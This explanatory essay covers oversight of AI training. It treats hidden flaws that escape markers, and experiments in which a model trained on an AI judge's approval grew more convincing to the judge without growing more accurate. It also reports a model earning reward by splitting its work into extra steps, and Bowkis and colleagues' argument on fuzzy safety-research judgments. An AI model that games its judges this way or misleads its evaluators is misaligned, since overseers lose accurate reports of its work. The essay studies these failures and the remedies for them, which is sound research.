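When marks become rarer during training, the learner may be making fewer mistakes, or it may be making mistakes that the marker doesn't notice. Suppose a set of answers contains 80 visible flaws, which the marker catches 90% of the time, and 20 hidden ones, which the marker catches 10% of the time. Training then removes nine tenths of the visible flaws. The table compares two possible outcomes.

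| | Before training | Hidden flaws unchanged | Half of the removed flaws return in hidden form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible flaws | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Hidden flaws | 20 | 20 | 56 |
| All flaws | 100 | 28 | 64 |
| Marks given | 74 | 9 | 13 |

The number of marks falls by more than 80% in both cases, but the number of flaws falls by 72% in the first and only 36% in the second. Someone who sees only the marks can hardly tell these outcomes apart. The marker also catches a smaller share of the remaining flaws, 33% in the first case and 20% in the second, down from 74%.

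The learner in this example need not deceive anyone. Training reinforces whatever the overseer leaves unmarked, including flaws that happen to look fine. More generally, Saunders and colleagues warned that if a model can produce good answers but nobody can explain what is wrong with the worse ones, training has no signal against the worse ones. Further training then favors answers that look good to people without being good.

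Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect with an AI judge that had no reference answers. A small model solved grade-school math problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. It then learned to prefer answers it had judged correct itself. After training, the judge accepted 94% of the model's answers, up from 72%, but only about 20% were right, the same as before. When training rewarded answers that were actually right, the gap between acceptance and accuracy didn't grow.

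The trained model's wrong answers also convinced judges built on models from other companies. Even when an answer needed approval from all three judges, one from the model's own family and two from other companies, 55% of the wrong answers passed. Training against all three judges together made the wrong answers even more convincing. This is a stronger version of the problem with using several human markers, where extra votes add little when the markers miss the same errors.

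The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the model's error rate, because no judge can accept more than 100% of answers. A model that is right 90% of the time can be overrated by at most 10 percentage points, while one that is right 20% of the time can be overrated by up to 80. Zhou found little or no inflation when the model was already accurate. The risk is greatest on work near the limit of the model's ability, where an overseer may also be least able to check it.

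The judge in this experiment gave verdicts on whole answers, so the result might not carry over to marks that locate errors. A marker who must point to a specific step may read more carefully, which could make errors harder to hide. But a model that learned from the position of its first error gained reward by splitting its work into more steps, so more detailed feedback also creates new ways to earn reward without improving. Training on human feedback can also teach models to mislead human evaluators, according to a study by Wen and colleagues that Zhou cites.

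The most effective remedy that Zhou tested was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the instructions only told it to recompute the answer. A related method, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer, also prevented the inflation when it supplied the training reward.

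This remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem, because an overseer who couldn't do the work has no independent answer to compare. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its rate of false approvals can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. The judge in the math experiment could solve 93% of the problems. A smaller judge, whose solutions to programming problems were mostly wrong, became slightly less reliable when it had to answer first.

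An opposing critic is more promising in that case, because a judge can sometimes check an objection without being able to solve the problem. Zhou mentions debate as a complementary approach but didn't test it. Elasky and colleagues tested how much a critic improves verdicts but didn't train a model on those verdicts. None of these studies has shown that the critic's advantage would last once a model had learned which flaws the critic tends to miss.

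Developers could also train systems to write solutions that are easier to check. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia and colleagues, describes an experiment in which one model learned to write correct solutions to grade-school math problems, another learned to write convincing wrong ones, and a weaker model learned to tell them apart. The first model's solutions became easier to follow but slightly less accurate than those of a model trained only for correctness.

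Whatever the training method, overseers can look for hidden flaws by having experts thoroughly examine a sample of the work and keeping the results out of training. In the table's example, such an audit would reveal whether 28 or 64 flaws remained, provided the experts could find the hidden ones.

### Research without agreed standards

All of this assumes that a flaw exists and that a good enough expert could point to it. Bowkis and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that some of the most important work won't meet this condition. They consider plans to have AI systems do AI safety research, with each generation helping to establish whether the next is safe.

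Fuzzy tasks, unlike crisp ones such as proving a theorem, have no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree on them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognize a bus in a photograph without being able to define what a bus looks like. Supervision becomes difficult when human judgment on a fuzzy task is also systematically wrong.

One such task is deciding what an indirect test shows about a system's future behavior. Researchers can't release a powerful system just to see whether it does harm, so they rely on substitutes such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Experts must then judge how far those results apply to the real system. If they disagree, their marks will too, and a model trained on those marks will learn the markers' most common view.

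Another case is combining evidence. Suppose three safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous tendency. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If they share an assumption that turns out to be false, that chance could be as high as 10%. A report might state each result correctly but combine them as if the tests were independent. If it never states the shared assumption, a marker may have no sentence to highlight.

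Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to make these problems worse. When AI systems are trained on human approval, the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, and systems trained in similar ways may share them.

Science has often recovered from shared misjudgments. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. But the recovery took decades and depended on being able to make mistakes safely. If a mistaken safety assessment leads a developer to release a dangerous system, the harm may come before anyone can correct the error.

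The paper presents an argument and doesn't measure how often such errors occur. Much safety research also consists of code, statistics and experimental designs, and trained reviewers confirmed most of the flaws planted in machine learning experiments. Marks could improve those parts even if the overall conclusion remained a matter of judgment.

Bowkis and colleagues see two options for that overall judgment. Developers could train systems on tasks that people can supervise and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks that people can't, but they could not directly check whether it had. Or they could divide a hard judgment into smaller questions that people can answer reliably. The researchers doubt that existing methods of doing this, including debate, are sufficient, because none has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same error.
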